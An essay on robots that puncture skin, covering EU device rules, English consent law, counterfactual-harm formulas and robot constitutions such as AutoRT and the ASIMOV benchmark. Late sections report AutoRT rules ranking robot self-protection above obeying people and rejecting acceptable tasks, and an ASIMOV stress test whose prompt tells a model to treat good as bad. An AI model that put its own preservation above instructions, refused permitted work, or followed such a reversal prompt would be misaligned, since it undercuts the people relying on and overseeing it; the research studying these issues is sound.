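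The manufacturer of an ordinary medical device can justify a risk by its benefit to patients. Annex XVI products have no medical benefit, so the European Union requires them to present no risk at all, or no more than "the maximum acceptable risk related to the product's use" that is consistent with a high level of protection. This test is stricter because a larger benefit can't justify a larger risk. A surgical laser that injures more patients may still be acceptable if it also saves more patients' sight, but better hair removal can't justify more injuries from a hair-removal laser.

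The general test gives no figure for the maximum acceptable risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose one without considering what clients want. Breast implants, which are on the list, require surgery. If clients' wishes didn't count, no surgical risk would be acceptable and nobody could sell the implants for cosmetic use. Those wishes seem to count when regulators decide how much risk is tolerable for a type of product, but a manufacturer can't use them afterwards to justify a higher risk.

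The list also has odd gaps. The Regulation covers an Annex XVI product only if the European Commission has issued detailed rules for it, called common specifications. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on qualification and classification of Annex XVI products* (2023), a non-binding interpretation of those rules, includes LED face masks for skin rejuvenation, in the second-highest risk class. But it excludes micro-needling equipment, which pierces the skin many times, and equipment for transferring hair follicles, because neither is used to fill the skin.

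A hair-transplant robot could therefore face very different requirements depending on its maker's claims. If the maker claims that the robot treats hair loss as a disease, it would probably be an ordinary medical device, with a benefit to weigh against its risks. It may fall outside the Regulation if the maker claims only that it improves a client's appearance.

A robot that injected cosmetic filler would raise a similar problem. The filler itself is covered, and absorbable fillers belong in the highest risk class. But the Medical Device Coordination Group notes that the specifications for fillers do not apply to active (broadly, powered) devices. On that reading, the filler would have to pass the strict test, but the robot injecting it would not unless its maker also claimed a medical purpose.

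### Which rules cover a tattoo robot

Annex XVI expressly excludes tattooing products and piercings. A tattoo robot would most likely count as machinery instead, since it is powered and has moving parts, though this is an inference from the general scope of machinery law. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), machines sold in the EU before January 20, 2027 must comply with a 2006 directive. Most of the new Machinery Regulation applies from that date, and it is meant to address the risks of robots and AI more directly.

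There may temporarily be a gap between the AI Act and the machinery rules for the software that chooses the needle depth. After the July 2026 amendment, a machine's manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, but the Commission may take until August 2028 to write the replacement requirements. Machinery rules have traditionally aimed to keep moving parts away from people, so the new requirements may not account for a machine whose needle has to enter the customer's skin.

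The European Union restricts harmful chemicals in tattoo inks, and the European standard in iTeh Standards' *Tattooing* covers sterilization, the suitability of clients and aftercare. These rules address infection and poisoning, but a needle can still go too deep even if it is clean and the ink is safe.

The European Commission could close this gap without a new law. It can add a group of products to Annex XVI when they resemble a medical device in their characteristics and risks. Aletta might now be that device, because it also drives a needle into skin to a depth that software sets.

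### When consent is no defence

Using a certified machine on someone can still be a crime. In England, consent makes a blood draw lawful treatment rather than battery, but it does not always make more serious injuries lawful.

The leading case is *R v Brown* (1993). A group of men had injured one another during consensual sadomasochistic sex. According to The Independent's law report, none of them complained or needed medical attention, and the police found out by chance. But the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld their convictions by three votes to two. The majority held that consent is no defence to wounding someone or causing actual bodily harm without a good reason.

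Actual bodily harm is any injury that interferes with a person's health or comfort and is more than transient or trifling. A wound is a break through the whole thickness of the skin. A blood draw is a wound by that definition, because the needle has to reach a vein. A tattoo may not be a wound if the needle stops in the dermis, but a large one could still be actual bodily harm.

Hair transplants and tattoos are lawful because judges have accepted a list of exceptions, including surgery, tattooing, ear-piercing, ritual circumcision and properly organised sport. In *BM, R v* (2018), a tattooist from Wolverhampton asked the Court of Appeal to extend the list. He had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple and split a third customer's tongue, all without anaesthetic. The prosecution accepted that all three had consented. His lawyer argued that the procedures were a natural extension of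 tattooing and piercing, and that allowing them respected the customers' autonomy.

The judges admitted that no clear principle unites the exceptions. Most either bring some social benefit or cover activities that would seem unreasonable to criminalise. But the judges did not think removing parts of a body was properly comparable to decorating it, and said that only Parliament could take the large step of exempting it. In their view, the tattooist had performed medical procedures for no medical reason. He pleaded guilty in February 2019 and was sentenced to 40 months in prison, according to Kingsley Napley's *Tongue splitting, ear removal and branding* (2019).

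Prosecutors had also considered charging him over objects he had implanted under customers' skin. Such implants can be legal products in the EU. The Finnish regulator Fimea's page *Products without a medical purpose* gives horn implants as an example of an Annex XVI product. Certifying an implant or a robot would not necessarily protect the person who uses it from prosecution.

### Does it matter who holds the instrument?

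Whether surgery is lawful clearly depends on who performs it. Lord Mustill, one of the judges in *Brown*, observed that many of the things surgeons do would be very serious crimes if anyone else did them. In *R v BM*, the Court of Appeal said that elective surgery is reasonable only if someone qualified performs it. The defendant, a tattooist, had worked fairly cleanly and neatly, but the judges held that consent could not depend on the quality of the work.

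That reasoning would also apply to a robot. If a tattooist had supervised a machine that removed the ear as well as any surgeon could, the customer would still have lacked the protections that come with a surgeon, including at least two meetings before the operation, a two-week cooling-off period, and someone trained to notice a psychological disorder and deal with complications.

The exception for tattooing depends more on the activity. Tattooists in England and their premises must register with the local authority, and working without registration is a separate offence. But the judges traced the exception to society's long acceptance of tattoos. The defendant in *R v BM* was registered for tattooing and piercing, but his registration did not help him when he went beyond those activities. A registered operator who used Blackdot for an ordinary tattoo would therefore probably be in the same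 legal position as one who used a handheld machine.

It is less clear what would happen if nobody operated the machine. The judges noted that the customer could have cut off his own ear without committing a crime. Foster asks in *Tongue Splitting, Nipple Excision, And Ear Removal* why the operator should be prosecuted but not the customer. The judges reasoned that one person's autonomy does not extend to involving someone else in what would otherwise be a crime. A client who programmed and started a robot alone might be injuring only himself. The supplier could still be responsible, especially if it chose how deep the machine may cut, but *R v BM* does not decide this. Dezeen reports that Blackdot is not a self-service device, so for now its operator is the obvious person to hold responsible.

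Hair transplants are harder to classify legally. The punch has to cut deep into the skin to free the hair's root, so each hole is probably a wound in the legal sense. The ARTAS robot works under a physician's control, which fits the exception for surgery. If a clinic let a technician run it with no doctor involved, that exception might not apply, even though the robot would make the same holes.

### Is wanting it enough?

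One answer is that the client's wish for the result is enough benefit to justify the injury. Nobody can judge what a tattoo is worth better than the wearer, and people accept pain and expense to get one. Medicine often treats appearance too. Zhu and colleagues point out that hair loss does not directly threaten life but can cause distress that leads to depression. If relief from that distress counts as a benefit, it would be strange to give no weight to the pleasure another man takes in the same kind of transplant.

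The argument for tighter limits is that a dangerous machine is harder to justify for a tattoo than for surgery, since a patient who refuses surgery may get sicker, while a client who refuses a tattoo only goes without one. The judges in *R v BM* added that some people who ask for extreme procedures may be vulnerable or mentally unwell, and that society bears part of the cost when things go wrong.

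These views are easier to reconcile than they seem for robots like ARTAS and Blackdot. A tattoo client has asked for thousands of punctures in the dermis, which is a good reason to allow them, but not for punctures that go too deep. Similarly, a hair-transplant patient has not asked for holes that yield no hair. A strict limit on unintended injuries would protect both while still letting them get what they came for.

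Such a ceiling would not have resolved *R v BM*, because the customers wanted the injuries that worried the judges. The judges' case for overriding consent is strongest for the ear, since removing it causes some hearing loss and risks paralysing part of the face. Their case is weaker for the nipple, where the surgeon's evidence was mainly that a plastic surgeon would not remove one for aesthetic reasons.

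## A formula for harm, applied to a needle stick

On the most widely accepted philosophical definition, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. A robot could in principle use this definition to calculate harm before it acts, and *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes a formula for doing so.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

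The paper's first example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate. Richens and colleagues say that doctors still prefer Treatment 1, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Half of the people Treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

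For a single patient, the formula is

harm = max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

benefit = max(0, actual utility − utility under the default action)

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the patient's own preferences. The formula measures harm against a *default action*, in this case no treatment. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under the default, so the formula averages over the possibilities. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how actions and hidden facts about the patient produce outcomes. The result is called *counterfactual harm*.

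A patient ends up either better or worse off than under the default, so benefit minus harm always equals the difference in utility. Averaging over all patients gives the paper's first theorem:

expected gain = expected benefit − expected harm

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, both treatments have an expected gain of 0.3. Treatment 1 gets there with a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and Treatment 2 with a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. A machine that maximizes expected gain can't tell them apart. Richens and colleagues therefore have it maximize a *harm-penalized utility* instead:

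V = utility − λ × harm

The number λ is the machine's *harm aversion*. Each extra unit of harm now takes an extra 1 + λ units of benefit to offset, so any λ above zero favours Treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues prove that an engineer can't always replace the causal model with a penalty on bad outcomes, such as deaths after Treatment 2. Under fairly weak conditions, any objective that scores only actions and their outcomes will fail after at least one possible change in how actions lead to outcomes. The machine will then pick an action that does more harm than another for no extra gain, even if it retrains. A hospital might never encounter such a change.

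Richens and colleagues applied the formula to trial data on the drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. Lowering the dose slightly from the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's average effect by only 2%. They tried harm aversions (λ) of 10 and 100, and argue that λ should be fairly large in medicine.

### A screening test in invented units

Suppose a robot offers a blood test that screens for a treatable disease. The puncture makes the patient 1 unit worse off, a complication makes them 20 units worse off, and finding the disease makes them 500 units better off. Complications happen in 0.6% of draws, the adverse event rate in Aletta's trial, and 2% of patients have the disease. All the numbers except the 0.6% are invented. The default action is not to draw blood, which counts as zero for everyone.

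| Patient | Share of patients | Utility compared with no draw |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no complication | 97.412% | −1 |
| Healthy, complication | 0.588% | −21 |
| Disease found, no complication | 1.988% | +499 |
| Disease found, complication | 0.012% | +479 |

The expected gain is 0.02 × 500 − 1 − 0.006 × 20 = 8.88. This is the expected benefit of 9.98 from the last two rows minus the expected harm of 1.10 from the first two.

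The robot will draw blood only if 8.88 is more than 1.10 × λ, which means λ must be below about 8.1. Even at λ = 10, the lower of the two values that Richens and colleagues tried, it would withhold a test worth nearly nine times the loss from the puncture. Better engineering would hardly help, because the puncture itself accounts for 0.98 of the 1.10 units of harm. A robot that never caused a complication would still not draw blood if λ were above about 9.2.

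The formula gives this result because it counts every healthy patient as harmed by the test. In hindsight that is true, since 98% of patients get a puncture and no diagnosis. But they agreed to the puncture before anyone knew who was ill, when each had a chance of a diagnosis worth 10 units on average.

One could object that reassurance also has value. If it is worth 2 units, a healthy patient with a clean draw comes out 1 unit ahead and no longer counts as harmed. Expected harm falls to 0.11, and the robot refuses only above a λ of about 97. Whether it offers the test at λ = 10 therefore depends on whether reassurance makes up for a pinprick, which is a strange basis for the decision given how much the test is worth to people who are ill.

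### A human draw as the default

Most people whose blood is drawn by a robot would otherwise have a person draw it. If the human draw is the default, the patient gets a puncture either way, so only the differences between the robot and the person count. Not drawing blood at all becomes the harmful choice. If the person causes complications at the same rate as the robot, skipping the draw has an expected harm of 9.98 and an expected benefit of 1.10, the same two numbers as before, swapped.

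Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever uses the formula. They suggest a placebo when the question is whether a drug is harmful, standard care when a doctor has neglected a patient, and doing nothing when a passer-by has no duty to help. These defaults are sensible, but a manufacturer could make a robot look harmless by comparing it with a clumsy phlebotomist instead. An inspector couldn't work out the robot's settings just by watching it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that observers can't infer an AI system's own estimate of the harm it does from its behaviour alone.

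Even with an agreed default, the data may not determine the harm. Suppose the robot misses the vein in 5.5% of patients and a phlebotomist misses in 5%. The robot harms the patients whom it misses and the phlebotomist would not have missed. If the same difficult veins defeat both, that is only 0.5% of patients. If the robot and the phlebotomist fail with entirely different people, it is 5.5%. In general,

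max(0, robot's miss rate − person's miss rate) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(robot's miss rate, person's success rate)

*Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) credits Tian and Pearl with a bound of this kind from 2000. A larger trial would measure the two miss rates more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow the gap between 0.5% and 5.5%. Records of how phlebotomists did with the patients the robot missed would narrow it a good deal, but the Zhongshan paper doesn't include them. Even those records wouldn't show exactly how the phlebotomists would have done on a first attempt, because by the second the patient is sore and nervous.

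The gap can change what the robot should do. Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 1 unit, and using the robot saves each patient a wait worth 0.1. The expected gain is 0.095 whichever patients the robot misses. But the expected harm could be anywhere from 0.0045 to 0.0495, so the λ at which the robot should hand over to a person could be anywhere from about 2 to 21. The two miss rates therefore don't determine whether a robot with λ = 10 should proceed or hand over.

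A hospital can use this range without settling what harm is or taking a view on counterfactuals. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* also interprets such bounds as limits on how much an ideal doctor, who knew what would suit each patient, could improve on treating everyone alike. A receptionist who knew in advance how each patient would fare could spare between 0.5% and 5.5% of patients a miss, compared with sending everyone to the robot.

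### Three tuberculosis treatments in a circle

In a reply with the same main title, *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue that counterfactual harm can rank treatments in a circle. Their hypothetical example has three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from worst (1) to best (6).

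| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A clinic that switched whenever a new option helped at least as many people as it harmed would start with no treatment, switch to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then have good reason to stop treating.

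This argument succeeds against a rule that counts the people who end up worse off. Sawant and Stensrud define harm that way, and they acknowledge that their definition ignores how much worse off each person is. The formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of the loss. If the ranks are used as utilities, all three options average exactly 3.5, so by the first theorem benefit equals harm in every pair, and the options tie instead of forming a circle. For example, weak antibiotics leave most patients one rank worse off than no treatment and a few patients much better off, and these losses and gains cancel out.

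Harm aversion doesn't bring the circle back. Suppose the clinic always uses its current treatment as the default and has some positive λ. It switches only if the expected gain is more than λ times the harm. Harm is never negative, so every switch raises expected utility, and the clinic can't return to an earlier treatment. If the default is fixed instead, each option gets a single score, and ranking options by score can't produce a circle either.

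A milder fault remains. When the averages are equal, as they are here, any positive λ ranks the default first, whichever option that is. Clinics that started with different treatments would each keep their own and regard the other two treatments as harmful.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, answer the objection differently. In their view, the circle comes from treating one decision as three separate two-way choices, and scoring all three options together gives a consistent order. But the order of two options can then depend on a third, even one that nobody can choose. A hospital might rank its nurses above its robot, then reverse the order after learning of a second robot that it can't buy.

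Sawant and Stensrud's stronger objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. They would call a treatment harmful only if its average utility is lower than that of standard care, which a trial can measure. The drawback is that this definition again rates Treatments 1 and 2 as equal.

Koch and colleagues discuss a result that makes this hard to avoid. Separate trial results are always enough to calculate a formula's average only if the formula adds up one term for each possible outcome. The harm formula doesn't have this form, because it compares outcomes within each patient. When there are only two options, any formula that does have this form recommends the same choice as ordinary expected utility. So if a robot can only draw the blood or leave it to a person, their two miss rates can't justify any harm aversion without further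 evidence or assumptions about which patients each would miss.

Harm aversion can also favour the more dangerous option. Koch and colleagues discuss an example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which a player of Russian roulette must choose between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of death. Suppose the chances are independent, and a rule gives twice as much weight to a death caused by choosing the safer gun as to a life saved by choosing it. The rule then favours the one-in-six gun. Likewise, suppose a robot misses 4.5% of patients, a phlebotomist misses 5%, and the misses are independent. Switching to the robot would spare 4.8% of patients a miss and cause one in another 4.3%. With any λ above about 0.12, the rule favours the phlebotomist, although patients then get more misses.

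Koch and colleagues reply that such a preference can be reasonable in other settings. A judge deciding whether to impose cash bail may give more weight to people whom bail drives to a new offence than to people it keeps from one, because the state caused the first kind of harm. This is a fair defence of the judge, but it's less convincing for a blood draw, where a patient has little reason to prefer a miss by a person to one by a machine.

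### A default level of well-being

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) replace the default action with a *default utility*, which in their examples is roughly what a person could fairly expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. Their test of causation is also broader. If a heart attack kills Batman a moment before a cannonball would have, they count the heart attack as the cause of his death and as a harm, even though he would have died either way.

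Richens and colleagues designed the account partly for cases like a rare allergic reaction, where a doctor follows the guidelines and the drug makes the patient far sicker than the original illness did. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero. Likewise, once robot blood draws became standard practice, a robot that hit a nerve would count as having done no harm, because the default would also be a robot draw. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone asking whether the drug itself did harm should compare it with no treatment. That gives the right result, but only because the person asking chose the comparison already knowing which result was right.

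In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which has since appeared in an expanded version, the amount of harm is

max(0, the lower of the default utility and the alternative's utility − actual utility)

If the default in the screening example is the value of a clean draw to each patient, it is −1 for a healthy person and 499 for one with the disease. A clean puncture then causes no harm, while a complication in a healthy patient causes a harm of 20. The expected harm is about 0.12 for drawing blood and 9.98 for not drawing it, so a robot that minimized harm would offer the test. Of the calculations so far, only this one separates the intended injury from the unintended ones.

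But that result depended entirely on the choice of default. If the default is each patient's present state, the puncture counts as a harm again, not drawing blood harms nobody, and the robot refuses. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, because people who disagree about harm can see exactly where they differ. A robot's designers therefore have to decide in advance which injuries a patient should expect.

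The two accounts also disagree about the original treatments. Beckers and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die after it and four fifths of those would have recovered with Treatment 2. They count the 20% of patients killed by Treatment 2 as harmed, including those the disease would have killed. They object that if the default is to give no treatment, leaving everyone untreated harms nobody and so looks better than Treatment 2. The objection holds for a rule that only minimizes harm. Under the harm-penalized utility, leaving everyone untreated scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the objection applies only when λ is above 3.

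Richens and colleagues have a counterexample of their own. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Under the causal account, the officer harmed the soldier, even though he would have died either way. Neither account matches intuition in every case, but the allergic reaction is much closer than the sharpshooter case to what can go wrong with a needle.

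### A patient who says no

None of these formulas has an input for consent, so two patients with the same veins and the same chance of disease get the same score even if one has agreed to the needle and the other has refused it.

The best defence of the formula is that utility is supposed to reflect the patient's own preferences. Someone who refuses a test presumably doesn't think it worth the needle, so the robot should have given the test a lower value. This is often true, but a patient can want the benefit and still refuse the needle, as in *Re MB*.

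Engineers could add a penalty for puncturing someone who has refused. Suppose the penalty is 50 units and λ is zero. The screening test has an expected gain of 8.88 before the penalty, so the robot leaves the patient alone. If finding the disease is worth 5,000 instead of 500, the gain before the penalty is 98.88, and the robot goes ahead. A higher finite penalty only raises the gain needed to override the refusal. An infinite penalty would always prevent the draw, but since no gain could outweigh it, it would be simpler to remove the draw from the robot's options before calculating.

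### Blood for somebody else

Suppose a dying patient needs blood, and the only match is a bystander who refuses to give any. Taking it by force would lower the bystander's expected utility by 1.12 units and give the patient a benefit of 500. With no draw as the default, a robot that adds up everyone's utility and harm would refrain only if λ were above about 445. But it offers the screening test only if λ is below 8.1. No value of λ both lets the robot offer a useful test to a willing patient and stops it from taking blood by force.

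Beckers and colleagues discuss a more drastic case, in which a hospital could save five patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. If everyone's default is their present state of health, killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so a rule that minimizes harm would forbid killing him. The same default would keep the robot from sticking the bystander, but it would also keep the robot from screening willing patients, as the last calculation with that default showed.

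Many philosophers would object to taking the bystander's blood because it uses an injury as a means. Under the *doctrine of double effect*, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence, a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect that they foresee but don't intend, if the good they are pursuing is important enough. They may not cause harm as a means to that good.

Two hypothetical hospital robots each injure a bystander while getting blood to a dying patient. The first hurries down a corridor with a bag of blood, and its software predicts that it will scrape the bystander on the way. The second pins the bystander down and draws the blood. If both injuries count as 1.12 units of harm and both robots save the patient, the formula gives them the same score, but the doctrine allows the first robot's action and forbids the second's.

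Applied literally, though, the doctrine gets an ordinary blood draw backwards. It seems to forbid the hole in the vein, which is the means by which blood reaches the tube, but to allow a bruise, which is only a side effect. The draw can't be defended just by saying that the phlebotomist intends to reach the blood and doesn't intend the damage. By that reasoning, as Philippa Foot showed in 1967, explorers trapped in a cave behind a stuck companion could blow him up and say that they meant only to clear the exit.

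Warren Quinn (1989) gives a better answer in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences*. He argues that the doctrine protects people from being made to serve purposes they have not accepted. The unwilling bystander is used in that way, but a patient who has agreed to a blood test isn't, and neither were the volunteers who accepted an extra puncture for research in the early phases of Aletta's trial.

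The strongest objection to the doctrine is that an agent's intentions don't determine what the agent may do. T. M. Scanlon (2008) argues in *Moral Dimensions* that intentions mostly matter when we judge the person, and that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it. The objection seems even stronger for a robot, which may not have intentions at all. But the distinction can be drawn without them. If the bystander had stayed at home, the first robot could still have delivered its blood, while the second would have had none to deliver. Engineers can identify that difference with a causal model. Richens and colleagues have a version of their formula that measures benefit along particular causal routes. It could flag a benefit produced through somebody's injury, but someone would still have to write a rule for handling it.

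### Gold from an aeroplane

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, Seana Shiffrin (1999) asks when it is acceptable to injure people for their own good without their consent. In her example, a rich man wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island but has no way to contact them. He drops gold from a plane, taking care not to hit anyone. Most people are delighted, but one piece breaks an islander's arm. On balance, the islander is glad of the money, though he isn't sure he would have agreed to the deal.

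Shiffrin thinks the rich man wronged him. A rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm to save them from something worse, such as drowning, but nobody may break someone's arm merely to make them richer, unless they agree. She also rejects the comparative idea of harm and counts a broken arm as a harm in itself, however much gold comes with it.

The harm formula can't account for this complaint. If the broken arm costs 50 units and the gold is worth 5,000, the man is 4,950 units better off, and his harm is zero. Raising λ makes no difference, because λ multiplies zero. The screening example also offset injury against benefit, so a patient with both a diagnosis and a complication counted only as someone who had benefited. Beckers and colleagues distinguish harm from *strict harm*, which excludes a lesser injury that prevents a worse one, as when a self-driving car hits a fence to avoid a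 deadlier crash. That distinction covers Shiffrin's rescuer but not the gold, if the default is the islander's life before the aeroplane came, because he ends up better off than that.

Her argument distinguishes fairly well between the robots in this field. A blood test may detect a disease in time to prevent something worse, so it might be acceptable to draw blood from an unconscious patient in an emergency. A tattoo is a pure benefit, so a machine should never give one to somebody who hasn't asked. The formula would allow the tattoo if the person was likely enough to be pleased with it.

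The best reply to Shiffrin is that people accept exceptions when the injury is small. Parents make children practise the violin until their fingers hurt, usually to give them something good rather than to prevent a worse harm. If the gold had only scratched the islander, few people would think the rich man had done anything seriously wrong, and a needle stick is closer to the scratch than to the broken arm. Perhaps injuring someone for a pure benefit just needs a much better justification than injuring them to prevent harm.

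Without a baseline, it is hard to tell preventing harm from giving a benefit. Screening that prolongs a patient's life might be saving them from an early death, or giving them extra years that nobody a century ago would have expected. Shiffrin's argument therefore needs something like a default too. The reply is much weaker, though, when the patient can speak. A scratch may be easy to forgive when there was no way to ask, but staff can nearly always ask a patient who has come for a blood test.

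## Written rules for general-purpose robots that must not hurt people

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a story he published in 1942, forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. These two requirements conflict when a patient needs a blood test, because the puncture is an injury and skipping it may leave an illness untreated. Aletta's makers could avoid this conflict by writing limits for one procedure, but it is much harder to avoid for a robot meant to do many jobs around people.

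### A machine that pricks fingers

In 2016 the artist and roboticist Alexander Reben presented a machine that breaks the First Law on purpose. A visitor puts a finger under a small robot arm, a sensor detects it, and the software either pricks the finger or doesn't. CIO reports that the needles are the replaceable kind that people with diabetes use, and calls the algorithm random. But Reben told KPBS (2016) that the decision is not random, though even he can't predict it. He doesn't know the probability of a prick either, according to Futurism's *Scientists Created a Robot that Randomly, and Intentionally, Hurts People. Here’s Why*.

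Reben says the machine hurts people "in the most minimal way possible". The prick is much like the one a person with diabetes makes to measure their blood sugar, but the visitor gets no reading. Unless the visitor enjoys the suspense, the prick harms them with no benefit, so a robot designed only to serve the visitor's welfare would never do it, whatever its harm aversion λ.

Still, most people would probably see nothing seriously wrong with the machine, because visitors choose to put a finger in it. If Reben had hidden the same needle in a door handle, the injury would be identical, but he might well have faced criminal charges. Consent makes the difference, since the prick has no medical benefit. The consent is imperfect, though, because nobody can tell visitors how likely they are to be pricked.

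### Limits that rest on when pain begins

Engineers have a more practical version of the First Law for factories in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It limits how hard a robot may press against or bump into different parts of the body, based on when people begin to feel pain. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the specification as early guidance on limiting such robots' power and force. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, takes the same approach.

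Pain is a sensible limit for accidental contact with a blunt machine. It usually starts before there is any lasting damage, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold has some margin for error. But the limits cover pressure as well as force, and

pressure = force ÷ contact area

Suppose a padded robot arm pushes with 10 newtons over one square centimetre of skin, and a needle pushes with 0.1 newtons over a hundredth of a square millimetre. With these invented numbers, the needle uses a hundredth of the force but produces a hundred times the pressure. If it pressed gently enough to meet a pressure limit meant for blunt contact, it would only dent the skin.

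Numbing the arm wouldn't make the pain test suitable either. The patient would feel nothing, but the needle would still make a hole and could still go through an artery. Pain is a poor guide to the damage a sharp tool does, because the tool can also hurt while doing little harm.

These standards are for industrial robots, so nobody is likely to test Aletta against them. A robot that both carried boxes and drew blood would need some combination of rules. These could keep the contact limits for its arms and body and exempt only the needle, which would need its own limits on position and depth.

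### AutoRT's robot constitution

Google DeepMind tried writing the rules in English. Its AutoRT system sent robots around four office buildings for seven months to gather training data, and they made about 77,000 attempts at tasks such as picking up a sponge. A language model chose the tasks, and its prompt included a list of rules called a "robot constitution" (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, *AutoRT*, 2024).

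The list began with a shortened First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being. Ahn and colleagues dropped the clause about inaction because their robots could do so little. They also ranked protecting the robot above obeying people, because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage the robot than the reverse. Other rules banned tasks "involving humans, animals or living things" and any contact with sharp or electrical objects. A blood draw would break at least three of these rules.

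These bans suited the robots, which were too unreliable at simple tasks, such as picking up a sponge, to be trusted with a needle. A simple picking program, which made most of the attempts, succeeded 21% of the time, and a learned model called RT-2 succeeded 4.7% of the time.

AutoRT applied the rules twice. The model proposed tasks with the rules in its prompt, then accepted or rejected each proposal under a second prompt containing the same rules. In a sample of 259 proposals, Ahn and colleagues judged 31 unsuitable. This second step rejected 17 of them. The other 14 were all tasks for a person to carry out by remote control, and the operators refused them. Going by the published totals, the second step also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks.

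The rules helped more in scenes designed to cause trouble, where Ahn and colleagues put lifelike toy animals, sharp objects or people in front of the robot. Without the rules, 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. With the rules in both steps, 83% were, but about one in six was still a task the robot should not attempt.

So the engineers also used safeguards outside the constitution. Someone had to keep the robots in sight unless their workspace was fenced off, staff removed dangerous objects in advance, and each robot had an emergency stop button. The robots also paused if the force on their joints passed a threshold.

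### How the ASIMOV benchmark makes and scores rules

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used AI models to generate rules from pictures instead of writing every rule by hand. It also introduces the ASIMOV benchmark to test them. "Semantic safety" means avoiding dangers that depend on what things are, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. A robot can avoid collisions without knowing what the objects around it are.

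The process starts with a photograph of an ordinary home or office. A model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a dining table, and an image generator edits the photograph to match. The model then generates several situations for the picture, good and bad instructions for each situation, and rules against the bad instructions. One rule from the chainsaw picture is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". In the best method for combining rules, a program keeps a rule only if it adds something new and doesn't conflict with the others.

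A language model can then amend the rules automatically. It generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, adds an exception or clarification, and repeats the process. Sermanet and colleagues illustrate this with surgery. A robot that strictly followed the First Law might refuse to perform a life-saving operation because the law forbids injuring anyone, so the amendment requires it to minimize harm instead.

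To score a set of rules, the researchers give a model the rules, a situation and an instruction, and ask whether the instruction breaks the rules. The score is how often the answer matches people's judgments of whether the instruction is undesirable. They repeat the test with a prompt that tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying the rules. This shows how much the rules help when the model's own judgment is unreliable. The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

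| Rules | Length in characters | Normal score | Score with good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 650 | 83.0% | 56.5% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Do what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

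The headline result, 84.3%, is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, the 128 rules, which are as long as a short book, scored only about four percentage points higher than no rules. A single instruction to act like a good person scored slightly higher than the 128 rules. The model without rules was also somewhat disadvantaged because its question was vaguer. Most of the normal score therefore comes from what the model already knows. The long list is more useful as protection against a model that someone has tampered with.

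Amending Asimov's laws made them perform worse on this test, even though the surgery example suggests they need amending. Everyday scenes rarely call for injuring anyone, so an exception that allows it may mostly give the model more chances to make mistakes. The drop in the normal score after one amendment could be due to chance, but the drop in the reversed score is too large for that.

"Minimize harm" is also only a start, because it would allow the same operation on a patient who has refused it.

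### What the tests leave out

None of the example questions in Sermanet and colleagues' paper involves an injection or an operation. Surgery appears only in the thought experiment about the First Law. The training set contains over two million automatically generated instructions about injuries, so some may well mention a syringe. But the injury questions are based on reports from American emergency departments, where punctures typically come from stepping on a nail. A model trained on such cases will learn to treat broken skin as an accident to prevent.

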